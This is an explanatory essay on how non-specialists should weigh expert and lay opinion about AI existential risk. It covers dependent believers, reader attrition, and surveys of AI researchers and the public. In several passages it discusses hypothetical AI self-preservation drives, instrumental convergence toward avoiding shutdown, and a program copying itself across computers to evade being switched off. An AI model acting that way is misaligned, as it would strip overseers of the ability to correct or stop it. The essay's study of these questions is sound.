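Suppose two experts, E and F, both believe a claim H about AI risk. Their shared belief supports H to the degree given by the likelihood ratio [P(E believes H | H) / P(E believes H | not H)] × [P(F believes H | E believes H, H) / P(F believes H | E believes H, not H)]. The first factor measures the evidence from E's belief, and the second measures how much F's belief adds once we know E's. If F would repeat E's view whether or not H were true, the second factor is 1 and F's agreement adds no evidence. If F has tested the argument and is more likely to agree with E when H is true than when it is false, the second factor is greater than 1 and F's agreement adds support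 for H.

The left-hand ratio measures the evidence from the expert, and the right-hand ratio measures what the follower adds. The right-hand ratio is 1 for a non-discriminating reflector, a follower who is equally likely to agree with the expert whether the expert is right or wrong. Such a follower might agree only 40% of the time and still add nothing, as long as the rate is 40% in both cases.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the basic case is sound, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert accepts it, and this expert is four times as likely to accept a sound argument as an unsound one. The odds rise to 4 to 9, or 31%. What happens next depends on who else accepts it (the figures are again invented):

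| Second believer | Ratio added | Odds | Credence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure repeater | 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Partial filterer, who accepts 90% of the expert's true claims and 60% of the false ones | 1.5 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Independent expert, as good as the first | 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |

A thousand pure repeaters would still leave the reader's credence at 31%. The partial filterer is more informative when he disagrees than when he agrees. He rejects 10% of the expert's true claims and 40% of the false ones, so his rejection divides the odds by four and brings the reader's credence back to 10%.

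Someone who repeats everything a good expert believes is right as often as the expert. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett gives the example of a student who looks at the answers of three able friends, each working alone, and adopts whichever is most popular. She may be right more often than any of them, but anyone who has already seen the three answers learns nothing from hers. A journalist who accurately reports what most AI researchers think is in the same position. Her article is useful to readers who don't know what the researchers think, but it doesn't count as another independent opinion.

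People's judgments can also be dependent even if they have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut and one person who judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say a chicken is male and the one says it is female, it is about equally likely to be either, because the millions have in effect used a single method. Something similar probably happens with AI risk. Many people dismiss it because earlier fears about new technology did not come true, and many accept it because more intelligent species have tended to prevail over less intelligent ones. People can easily think of either argument without having heard it, so many people who rely on one of them should count for little more than one person who does.

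Barnett's test for complete dependence is whether you could predict the follower's opinion with certainty from the expert's. Partial predictability doesn't show that anyone is copying. If two people are each right five times out of six, they must agree at least two thirds of the time, because they are both good at the subject. Goldman's formula therefore compares how often the follower agrees with the expert when the claim is true with how often he agrees when it is false, rather than using his overall rate of agreement.

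The philosopher John Pollock suggested that a novice who doesn't know whether two experts are independent should treat them as independent until there is a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people who work on the same subject have very often learned from the same third person. His caution seems right for AI risk, where a few prominent writers supply many of the arguments on each side.

### Followers who chose their source well

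In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate this with a weather forecast. Several sensible people believe that tomorrow will be cold only because a meteorologist says so. They are non-discriminating reflectors, because they would believe him whether or not he was right about tomorrow. But they listen to him because they know his record. Even if they are bad at forecasting, they may be good at judging forecasters, in which case their trust gives a newcomer a reason to trust him too.

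The worked example did not account for this, because it treated the expert's ratio of 4 as certain. Suppose instead that the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the supposed expert is guessing. A real expert accepts a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, while a guesser accepts either half the time. The ratio is then 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9, and the expert's opinion raises the reader's credence from 10% to only 17%. If the reader then learns that well-informed people follow this expert, and becomes 90% sure that the expertise is real, the ratio rises to about 3.3 and the credence to 27%. But no number of followers can raise the credence above 31%, the figure for someone whose expertise is certain, because followers are evidence that the expertise is real and haven't tested the claim themselves.

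Barnett distinguishes vouching for someone from agreeing with her. In Barnett's example, a student decides that another is good at logic and plans to copy her answer, but misses the exam through illness. His good opinion of her is evidence even though he never gave an answer. How much a follower's trust is worth therefore depends on how he chose whom to follow. His trust in an AI researcher is worth something if he has compared the researcher's past predictions with what happened, but nothing if he follows the researcher because his friends do. Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people decide one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones chose. After a few matching choices, it can be sensible for everyone else to ignore their own information and copy, so a huge crowd may reflect the judgement of the first two or three people.

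Lackey objects that people rarely depend on others blindly. A rational person considers whether a source is reliable, watches for contrary evidence, and compares the source's claims with what she already believes. Dependence can also be partial. If two specialists accept a claim after reading the same new book, each has used her own knowledge to judge it, so their agreement is stronger evidence than one specialist's opinion.

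Goldman can accept most of this. He describes two ways a second believer can add evidence. She might have her own source, such as a separate experiment, or she might start from the expert's reasons, think of objections the expert never considered, and find that they fail. In both cases she had a chance to notice a mistake that the expert missed.

Checking an answer adds evidence only if it sometimes changes the answer. Barnett compares a student who double-checks every copied answer and never alters one with a student who finds and corrects half the mistakes. The first student's agreement adds no evidence. The second always keeps a correct answer and keeps a wrong one half the time, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2, which would take the reader from 31% to 47% in the worked example. Both students could truthfully say they had checked, so when someone says "I've looked into AI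 risk and it holds up", or "I've looked into it and it's nonsense", it helps to ask what finding would have led them to say the opposite.

### Whether autonomous experts are more reliable

Experts can repeat each other too. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that agreement among experts is a better guide to the truth when they are more *autonomous*, meaning that other experts' opinions have less direct influence on what they accept. An expert is still autonomous if she reads a colleague's argument and finds it convincing, but not if she accepts the conclusion because the colleague does.

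He proves that if all the members of a group accept a claim, the claim is more probable when the group is less dependent, other things being equal. He measures dependence by dividing the probability that all the members accept the claim by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. The proof compares two groups whose members, matched one to one, are equally likely to accept the claim. It also assumes that the two groups are equally likely to accept the claim unanimously if it is true.

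Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, replies that the assumption about agreement on the truth does all the work. Members of a dependent group agree with each other more often. If the extra agreement can't occur when the claim is true, it must occur when the claim is false, and then of course the dependent group looks worse. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that two fairly autonomous experts both accept it 60% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. When they both accept it, the probability that it is true is 86%. Now take two more dependent experts who both accept it 45% of the time overall, compared with 35% for the autonomous pair:

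| Assumption about the dependent pair | Both accept if true | Both accept if false | Probability of truth when both accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same agreement on truths as the autonomous pair | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| Same agreement on falsehoods as the autonomous pair | 80% | 10% | 89% |

Reversing Dellsén's assumption, as in the second row, reverses his result. As Wright says, mathematics alone can't settle the question. The answer depends on whether people who rely on each other mostly spread truths or mistakes.

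Wright still thinks autonomy is valuable, because different experts know different things and each may see a problem that the others can't. An expert who accepts a conclusion on another's word doesn't use her own knowledge to look for problems. Autonomy is therefore worth little among people who all think alike. Ten identical experts who each decide alone have in effect checked the same evidence ten times. Wright would expect three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve to miss more than a group containing one of them, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist.

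On this account, a non-specialist judging the basic case should give extra weight to agreement between people with different knowledge. An economist who accepts or rejects the case after thinking hard about how firms behave adds evidence that a second machine-learning engineer from the same office may not.

Different reasons for the same conclusion can also conflict. One sceptic might say that superhuman AI is impossible, and another that it will arrive soon but be kind because intelligence brings moral insight. A reader who gives each reason a 30% chance of being right can add them, since they can't both be true, and conclude there is at least a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But each sceptic rejects the other's reason, so if the reader takes them both seriously as experts, 30% may be too high for either reason.

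### Who reads to the end

People who have read a lot about AI risk are often worried about it, as surveys of AI researchers also suggest, but this could happen even if the arguments were bad. The economist Philip Trammell explains how in his essay *But have they engaged with the arguments?* People who find the first argument weak tend to stop reading, and others stop at each later argument, so those who reach the advanced arguments are mostly people who agreed with the earlier ones.

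Imagine a case with five steps. Each reader has a 70% chance of accepting each step, and gives up at the first step he rejects. A thousand people start:

| Step | Read it | Accept it | Stop here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 |
| 5 | 240 | 168 | 72 |

Of the people who read the whole case, 70% accept it, which believers find very reassuring. But if all 1,000 had read every step, with the same chance of accepting each, only 17% would have accepted all five. Whenever a sceptic explains where he stopped, believers can truthfully reply that most people who considered that step accepted it, and that they themselves have all read further. They can say this to every sceptic, even though sceptics are 83% of the people who started.

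Suppose an argument has five steps, and readers stop at the first one they reject. At each step, a sound argument would convince 80% of the remaining readers and an unsound one 70%. Learning that most people who reach the last step are convinced therefore tells a reader very little, because that is true of both arguments. The share of starters who end up convinced is more useful, at 33% for the sound argument and 17% for the unsound one, but people rarely know it because nobody counts the readers who gave up partway.

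The effect is larger if something unrelated to the argument drives critics away. A writer who is rude to opponents, or whose case runs to half a million words, will have fewer careful critics, and his admirers may take the lack of good replies as proof that no good reply exists. Swindlers can use the same effect deliberately. An email that promises a share of a lost fortune may work better with an absurd opening, because the people who reply anyway are the most likely to pay.

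This happens to sceptics too. When a book argues that fears about AI are hype, most of the people who finish it liked the first chapter, and they may come away thinking that everyone who has looked into the matter agrees.

Believers can reasonably reply that some of those who stop early never understood the argument, and that a person who rejects something he has misread gives no evidence about it. If half of the 832 early leavers and late rejecters in the example had misunderstood the step where they stopped, leaving them out would raise the share who accept the case from 17% to 29%. That is a large correction, but 29% is still far below 70%. The correction should be larger in some subjects. If only a few people can follow a difficult proof, the majority's failure to accept it is little evidence against it, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the few who accept it have understood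 it or fooled themselves.

Believers usually decide who has misunderstood the argument, and they can easily treat rejection itself as proof of misunderstanding. A better check is to ask the person who left to explain the step he rejected. If he explains it correctly and still rejects it, he should count as a reader who found the argument weak, even if he never read the rest.

### Signs of filtering

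Nobody can measure the probabilities in Goldman's formula for a friend or a newspaper columnist, but some behaviour is evidence that a person filters. Learning whether one person filters makes little difference. If a reader thinks an acquaintance is equally likely to be a pure repeater or the partial filterer of the worked example, his agreement raises her credence from 31% to about 35%. If she is 90% sure that he filters, it rises to 39%. The difference is much larger for a group, since agreement from ten partial filterers who each judged the expert's argument separately would raise her credence to 96%, while agreement from ten repeaters would leave it at 31%.

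One such sign is being able to summarise the opposing case in a way that the people who hold it accept. The economist Bryan Caplan named this the ideological Turing test. A sceptic fails if he says that the basic case is about robots becoming conscious and hating us, because none of its four steps mentions consciousness or hatred. A believer fails if he says that sceptics just can't imagine machines improving. Passing shows that someone didn't reject the other side through misunderstanding, but not that the other side's case could have changed his mind, since a good barrister can state the opposing case without considering whether to accept it. In one forecasting project, worried and sceptical participants could summarise each other's views but still didn't converge.

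It also helps to ask people which premise of their argument is weakest, because someone who has tested an argument will usually have noticed where it nearly failed. Grace's remark that she doesn't know what kind of system machine-learning training most naturally produces is a good answer from someone who takes the risk seriously. A sceptic who relies on the claim that AI will remain a tool might say he is least sure that companies will keep choosing tools over systems that act on their own. But people can memorise a concession along with the rest of the argument, or offer a harmless one to seem fair. It is therefore useful to ask how much their confidence in the conclusion would fall if the weak premise were doubtful. If someone gives each of four steps a 90% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has a 66% chance of holding, and lowering one step to 50% reduces that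 to 36%. Someone whose confidence wouldn't change at all believes the conclusion for some other reason.

A person who can say what would change his mind has at least connected his belief to something in the world. His answer should name something specific that could happen before the catastrophe does, and the evidence should be able to go against him. Some believers treat misbehaviour by an AI system as a sign of danger and good behaviour as a sign that the system is hiding its intentions. Some sceptics treat a failure as proof that AI is too stupid to be dangerous and a success as proof that it does what we want. Neither group can count both outcomes in its favour, because if one outcome makes a claim more likely, the opposite outcome has to make it less likely, though perhaps only slightly. If something he named has already happened, how he responded is better evidence than what he says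 he would do.

Repeaters tend to reuse the examples they were given, so it can help to ask about a new case. One could ask a believer whether the argument applies to a system whose only goal is to win a chess match by Friday, and if not, which step fails. If a sceptic says that we can always switch a machine off, one could ask how this would work for a program that had copied itself onto thousands of computers in different countries. A good answer shows that the person understands the argument and can use it without help, but not that the argument is sound, because people can apply a false theory consistently and ingeniously. A slow or clumsy answer may only mean that someone isn't used to thinking aloud.

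The sign most closely connected to Goldman's formula is that a person sometimes rejects arguments from his own side, which someone who merely repeats them never does. But people can also reject arguments without assessing them, as a case from Barnett illustrates. A student rolls a die and copies his neighbour's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He is usually right and sometimes disagrees with her, but his answer adds nothing to hers, because the die roll has no connection to which answer is correct. People who reject some of their own side's arguments to look independent, or because they dislike the person making them, are doing much the same thing. It therefore matters which arguments they reject and why. Someone who thinks the risk is serious but can point to where a popular argument for it assumes its conclusion has probably tested that argument. So has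 a sceptic who tells other sceptics that "it's only predicting the next word" doesn't establish that a system is harmless.

It is only fair to ask the same questions of people we agree with. Most of us question opponents closely and allies hardly at all, so we end up thinking that our allies have tested their arguments and our opponents are just repeating theirs.

These signs are hardest to use on oneself, because almost everyone remembers thinking carefully about what they believe, so written evidence is better than memory. A reader could list the arguments from her favourite writers that she has rejected in the past year, or write down the weakest premise in the basic case before reading what critics say about it. She can also use Barnett's test and ask whether a friend who knew only which writers she follows could have predicted her opinion. If the friend could have predicted it with certainty,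 her opinion adds nothing to those writers' opinions, and rereading their argument doesn't make it stronger.

Repeating an expert's argument without testing it is fine on most subjects. Nearly everyone believes that smoking causes cancer without having examined the studies. The mistake is to treat a belief taken from an expert as further evidence that the expert is right, or to tell other people that one has checked the argument when one hasn't.

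### Reporting one's own impression separately

One way to avoid that mistake is to report two opinions: what one would think from examining the evidence oneself, and what one thinks after taking other people's opinions into account. People who discuss AI risk online often call the first an *independent impression* and the second an *all-things-considered* view.

Doctors already do something like this when a patient asks for a second opinion. As Dellsén points out, the new doctor may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report what she concludes from the symptoms and test results alone. She may do so even if she privately thinks the first doctor is more likely to be right. This is honest because the patient asked for her own diagnosis, which would be less useful if she had already adjusted it towards the first doctor's.

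Dellsén uses the example to answer an objection by Zagzebski, who argues that people who trust themselves have no good reason to trust equally careful and able people any less. Dellsén grants that this may be right about belief. But an expert can *accept* a claim, meaning treat it as given for a particular purpose, without believing it all things considered. Similarly, when a judge tells jurors to disregard hearsay, they may still believe it but leave it out of their verdict.

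The practice prevents double counting. Suppose two friends have each examined the basic case and privately put the risk at 10%, while an expert they both read puts it at 40%. Each friend gives the expert half the weight and reports 25%. Someone who then averages the two friends and the expert gets 30%. If the friends had reported their own impressions, she would have got 20%. She meant to give the expert a third of the weight and has given him two thirds without knowing it. (Whether he deserves two thirds is another matter, but she should be the one to decide.)

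A non-specialist who has heard Hinton's opinion can't easily work out what she would have thought without it, so it is better to write down her impression before looking at other people's numbers. She may have no impression worth reporting on some steps of the argument, such as what kind of goals training produces. She can say so, and it would be a mistake to invent a number to seem independent.

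The all-things-considered view is normally the one to act on, because it uses more evidence. A voter might say, "From what I've read myself I'd put it at about 2%, but people who know much more than I do are worried, so I vote as if it were nearer 10%." Anyone collecting opinions can use her 2% as a separate, if weak, piece of evidence. They should be much more careful with her 10%, because most of it came from experts they may already have counted.

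## Surveys of AI researchers: what they believe and what they have read

Anyone who wants to defer to AI researchers has to know what they think, but the best-known opinions are the extreme ones. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. AI Impacts surveyed a wider group of researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

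### What researchers answered

In December 2024 AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal the year before to take a survey. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that across three versions of the question 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%.

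Those answers were 21 months old when they came out. The news outlet Cybernews ran a newer poll in October 2026, but it covered only 103 researchers, too few to show whether opinion has changed. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. A "major risk" could mean something much less severe than extinction.

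People still often quote the 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe in detail. It had 2,778 respondents, and each received one of three versions of the extinction question at random:

| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
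| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean for the first version was 16.2%. The median then doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but the answers changed less than this suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median, which is the middle answer when all are ranked, jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them give at least 10%. About 47% did so across the three versions in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. This shift of four or five percentage points was enough to double the median, while the mean rose by about two points.

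### Median, mean and wording

The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. In 2023, half the researchers who answered the first version said 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The other half must have averaged at least 27%. It is therefore misleading to say "the average researcher thinks there is a 16% chance", because most gave a lower figure. The median is also misleading, since it would stay at 5% even if everyone above it moved to 90%.

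A reader who considers every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, which gives each answer equal weight. But mistakes affect the mean more than the median. If one respondent in twenty misread the question and typed 100%, the mean would rise by about four points and the median would hardly change.

Wording can affect either number. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Yet the people AI Impacts asked about loss of control gave a higher median than those it asked about any AI catastrophe. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the groups were random samples of the same respondents. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

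All respondents also had to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, from extremely good to extremely bad ("e.g. human extinction"). The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Having to leave room for four other outcomes may have discouraged very high answers. Although 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

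Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. Portfolio mentions a separate survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could answer in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about disinformation because he thinks it is already happening.

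Some people may type 5% when they mean something far smaller. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes an earlier study in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who were asked in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it's hard to see why they would enter 5. This is a fair answer to the concern that rounding explains the median, but it doesn't show which format better captures people's real opinions.

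Even questions about ordinary technical progress produce large effects of this kind. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but they gave the same chance for every *occupation* by 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and couldn't explain it. The difference between a 5% and a 10% risk of extinction is too small to rely on when the same researchers' dates can shift by half a century depending on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations.

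### Who didn't answer

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. The share of all invited researchers who would give at least 10% on the first version of the extinction question could be anywhere from 7%, if none of those who didn't reply would, to 92%, if all of them would. The survey is informative only if the people who replied are reasonably like those who didn't.

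AI Impacts has good evidence that the median wasn't skewed by worried researchers being more likely to take part. Its invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. The strongest evidence is that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken part because they were afraid of AI risk.

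This check gives less assurance about the mean. About 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the subject. If they averaged 50% (an invented figure), leaving them out would lower the mean from 16% to about 12%. Other biases lower the estimates. People who took their first degree in Asia, for example, were less likely to respond, and their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher.

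In 2024 the response rate fell to 10%, and the survey probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical than company researchers that AI would bring explosive growth. A survey with more company researchers might therefore give higher figures for extinction risk, though someone can doubt explosive growth without doubting that risk.

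Public interviews can't fill this gap. In a series by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts, and members of safety teams were over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience's average answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was 50.5%.

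The best evidence against bias in the AI Impacts survey is that researchers who had hardly thought about AI risk gave the same median estimate as everyone else. But that also means the median may reflect little expertise on the subject. The figure of five per cent could be a considered estimate, or it could be what educated people say about something terrible that they can't rule out.

### Field's survey

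To find out what lies behind such answers, Severin Field asked researchers what they believed about particular arguments and which concepts they knew. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also approached fellows of a Cambridge programme on AI risks, who made up most of the safety researchers in his sample. About 10% responded, or 111 people. Roughly two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

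Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table covers six of them, showing the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement and the average rating in each group. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
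| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
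| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differ most from the others on whether the risks are overstated and whether people can always turn AIs off. Academics and industry researchers are close to neutral on both, so they aren't confidently dismissing the risk. At least 20% of respondents must have agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, because a risk can be smaller than the most vocal people warning about it claim and still deserve attention.

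The averages for safety researchers warrant caution because they almost certainly come from seven people. Every one of them, including those for the three statements left out of the table, is a multiple of one-seventh. The industry averages fit a group of fourteen.

Field finds two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a *controllable tool* tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that we can turn it off and that the risks are overstated. Those who see it as an *uncontrollable agent* expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge and think researchers should be concerned. Policy preferences correlate with these beliefs. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI. Believing that AIs can be reliably turned off is a reason to want AGI sooner, but wanting AGI may also lead people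 to that belief.

The clusters describe beliefs that tend to go together, but they don't divide researchers neatly into two camps. Field counted two beliefs as connected if their correlation was at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many respondents must hold some beliefs from each cluster.

### What the respondents had read

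*Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain intermediate goals whatever their final goals are. A system meant to cure a disease and one meant to win at chess would both fail if switched off too early, so both would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Gallow and Thorstad criticise an application of this idea, the claim that capable AI agents would seek power.

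At least 37% of Field's respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, though he writes in his abstract that only 21% had. The 21% are those who said they knew the concept well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16% knew a little. The remaining 63% had at most heard of it, and some of them knew the name, so the true figure is probably higher than 37%.

People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Since 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in advanced AIs, at least 14% of respondents agreed with this while knowing no more than the name of instrumental convergence. Similarly, 43% had at most heard of *empirical risk minimisation*, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Many of them probably do this at work without using the term.

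Respondents who were less familiar with instrumental convergence tended to think more strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation between familiarity and this opinion was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the opinion. With 111 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05.

A few safety researchers could produce most of this correlation. Suppose they averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, while everyone else averaged a little over 1. The difference between the groups would then give a correlation of nearly −0.2 by itself, even if familiarity made no difference among academics and engineers. (The familiarity averages are assumptions, but the ratings of risk are Field's.)

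### Whether reading causes concern

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. But the correlation between familiarity and concern could also arise because concerned people read more of the literature, because people who find the first arguments weak stop reading, or because working among worried colleagues makes people more concerned and teaches them the vocabulary.

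His experiment directly tested whether reading changes opinions. Respondents each received one of four short texts at random: a passage on AI alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. They then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the risk texts didn't clearly raise concern more than the news article did.

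The experiment neither supports nor refutes Field's explanation. Only 87 respondents got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a comparison of final ratings would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale, the distance from "neutral" to "agree". Reading for less than five minutes also doesn't make someone familiar with a literature. Field takes the result as a sign that the two worldviews resist change. If so, the main reason for the sceptics' doubts can't be the kind of unfamiliarity that a short introduction would fix.

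The 2023 AI Impacts survey offers a test with about 25 times as many people. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar, though somewhat higher, probabilities to those who had hardly thought about them. If unfamiliarity were a major cause of scepticism, the difference should have been much larger. Thinking about a subject isn't the same as reading its literature, but this suggests that any effect of familiarity on concern is modest. It also makes the rival explanation unlikely, because if concern strongly drove people to study the subject, the difference should again have been large.

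To separate the explanations properly, someone would have to measure researchers' opinions before they knew the arguments, assign some of them at random to a serious course of reading, and ask them all again months later. Without that evidence, a believer isn't entitled to say that sceptical researchers would change their minds if they read more.

In 2023, 55% of AI researchers surveyed said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. So each side can accuse the other of not knowing the relevant subject, and Field's figures give both accusations a little support.

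### Two kinds of competence

Knowing how to build AI systems is different from knowing the arguments about their risks. Field's most concerned respondents knew the safety concepts better but were slightly less familiar with machine learning, especially with harder topics such as Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model. This small difference is based on respondents' ratings of their own knowledge. Many engineers who build today's language models rarely need Markov random fields, so not knowing about them isn't strong evidence of incompetence.

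A non-specialist can give each kind of expertise more weight on the questions it helps to answer. Whether existing methods can produce AGI is mainly an engineering question. The safety researchers tended to think they can, while the academics and engineers tended to doubt it, which is a reason to be cautious about accepting the safety researchers' view. Opinion remains divided. In the Cybernews poll, which used a less demanding definition of AGI, 52% of researchers thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

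Experience with systems that have never resisted being turned off doesn't settle whether people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, because a capable system might act to prevent it. An engineer who relies on the off switch should be able to say what is wrong with the argument from instrumental convergence, whether or not he knows it by that name. A safety researcher who claims that training will produce a dangerous drive should likewise be able to explain how, in terms that people who train such systems recognise.

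Neither competence helps much with the parts of the basic case that concern how companies and governments behave. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may not be skilled at forecasting or know about the non-technical factors that shape AI's development.

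## Experiments on how lay audiences respond to AI risk arguments

AI researchers hardly changed their minds when Field gave them a short text on AI risk. Members of the public change their minds more readily, sometimes in the opposite direction to the argument. Seeing how other non-specialists react can help non-specialists judge how far to trust their own reactions, although the two most directly relevant studies are small.

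### Polls of the American public

Katja Grace and Nathan Young had collected ten arguments that AI is an existential risk, and in 2024 they wanted to see whether the ones they found least convincing would also fail to convince other people. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the resulting four polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Grace warns that the project was "small and scrappy", with no careful analysis or error checking.

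Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the texts were the collected arguments. The eleventh was a control. Grace and Young also introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

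In the main round, 65% of participants gave the same probability twice, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. Among those who read a real argument, the mean rose by about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the average answer of 24% (the median was 11%). If those who changed their answers had moved up or down at random, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would have occurred about 7% of the time. The main round is therefore only weak evidence that the arguments raised concern at all.

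The way people entered their answers made a large difference, probably larger than the arguments did. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and some pressed a button showing a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers much more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice, so some of the apparent changes of mind may not be real. People with buttons gave substantially lower probabilities from the start. Young suggests that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look acceptable.

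In the first round, by contrast, each argument came with counterarguments listed underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in 80 times. The people who lowered their estimates often also said they found the argument fairly compelling. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, the overall movement turned upward, so they think the counterarguments had caused the fall. That is the most likely explanation, but it rests on comparing different people in different rounds, and the first round had only 40 people.

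The counterarguments may have been weak. When Grace and Young published their list on LessWrong, one reader called its counterarguments consistently bad and offered stronger ones. If the poll used similar counterarguments to those on the list, participants may have been reacting to the mere existence of a reply. A commenter on the poll suggested following each counterargument with a response, but admitted that this might just change people's minds back. In that case, the opinions people report would depend mainly on which side's argument they read last.

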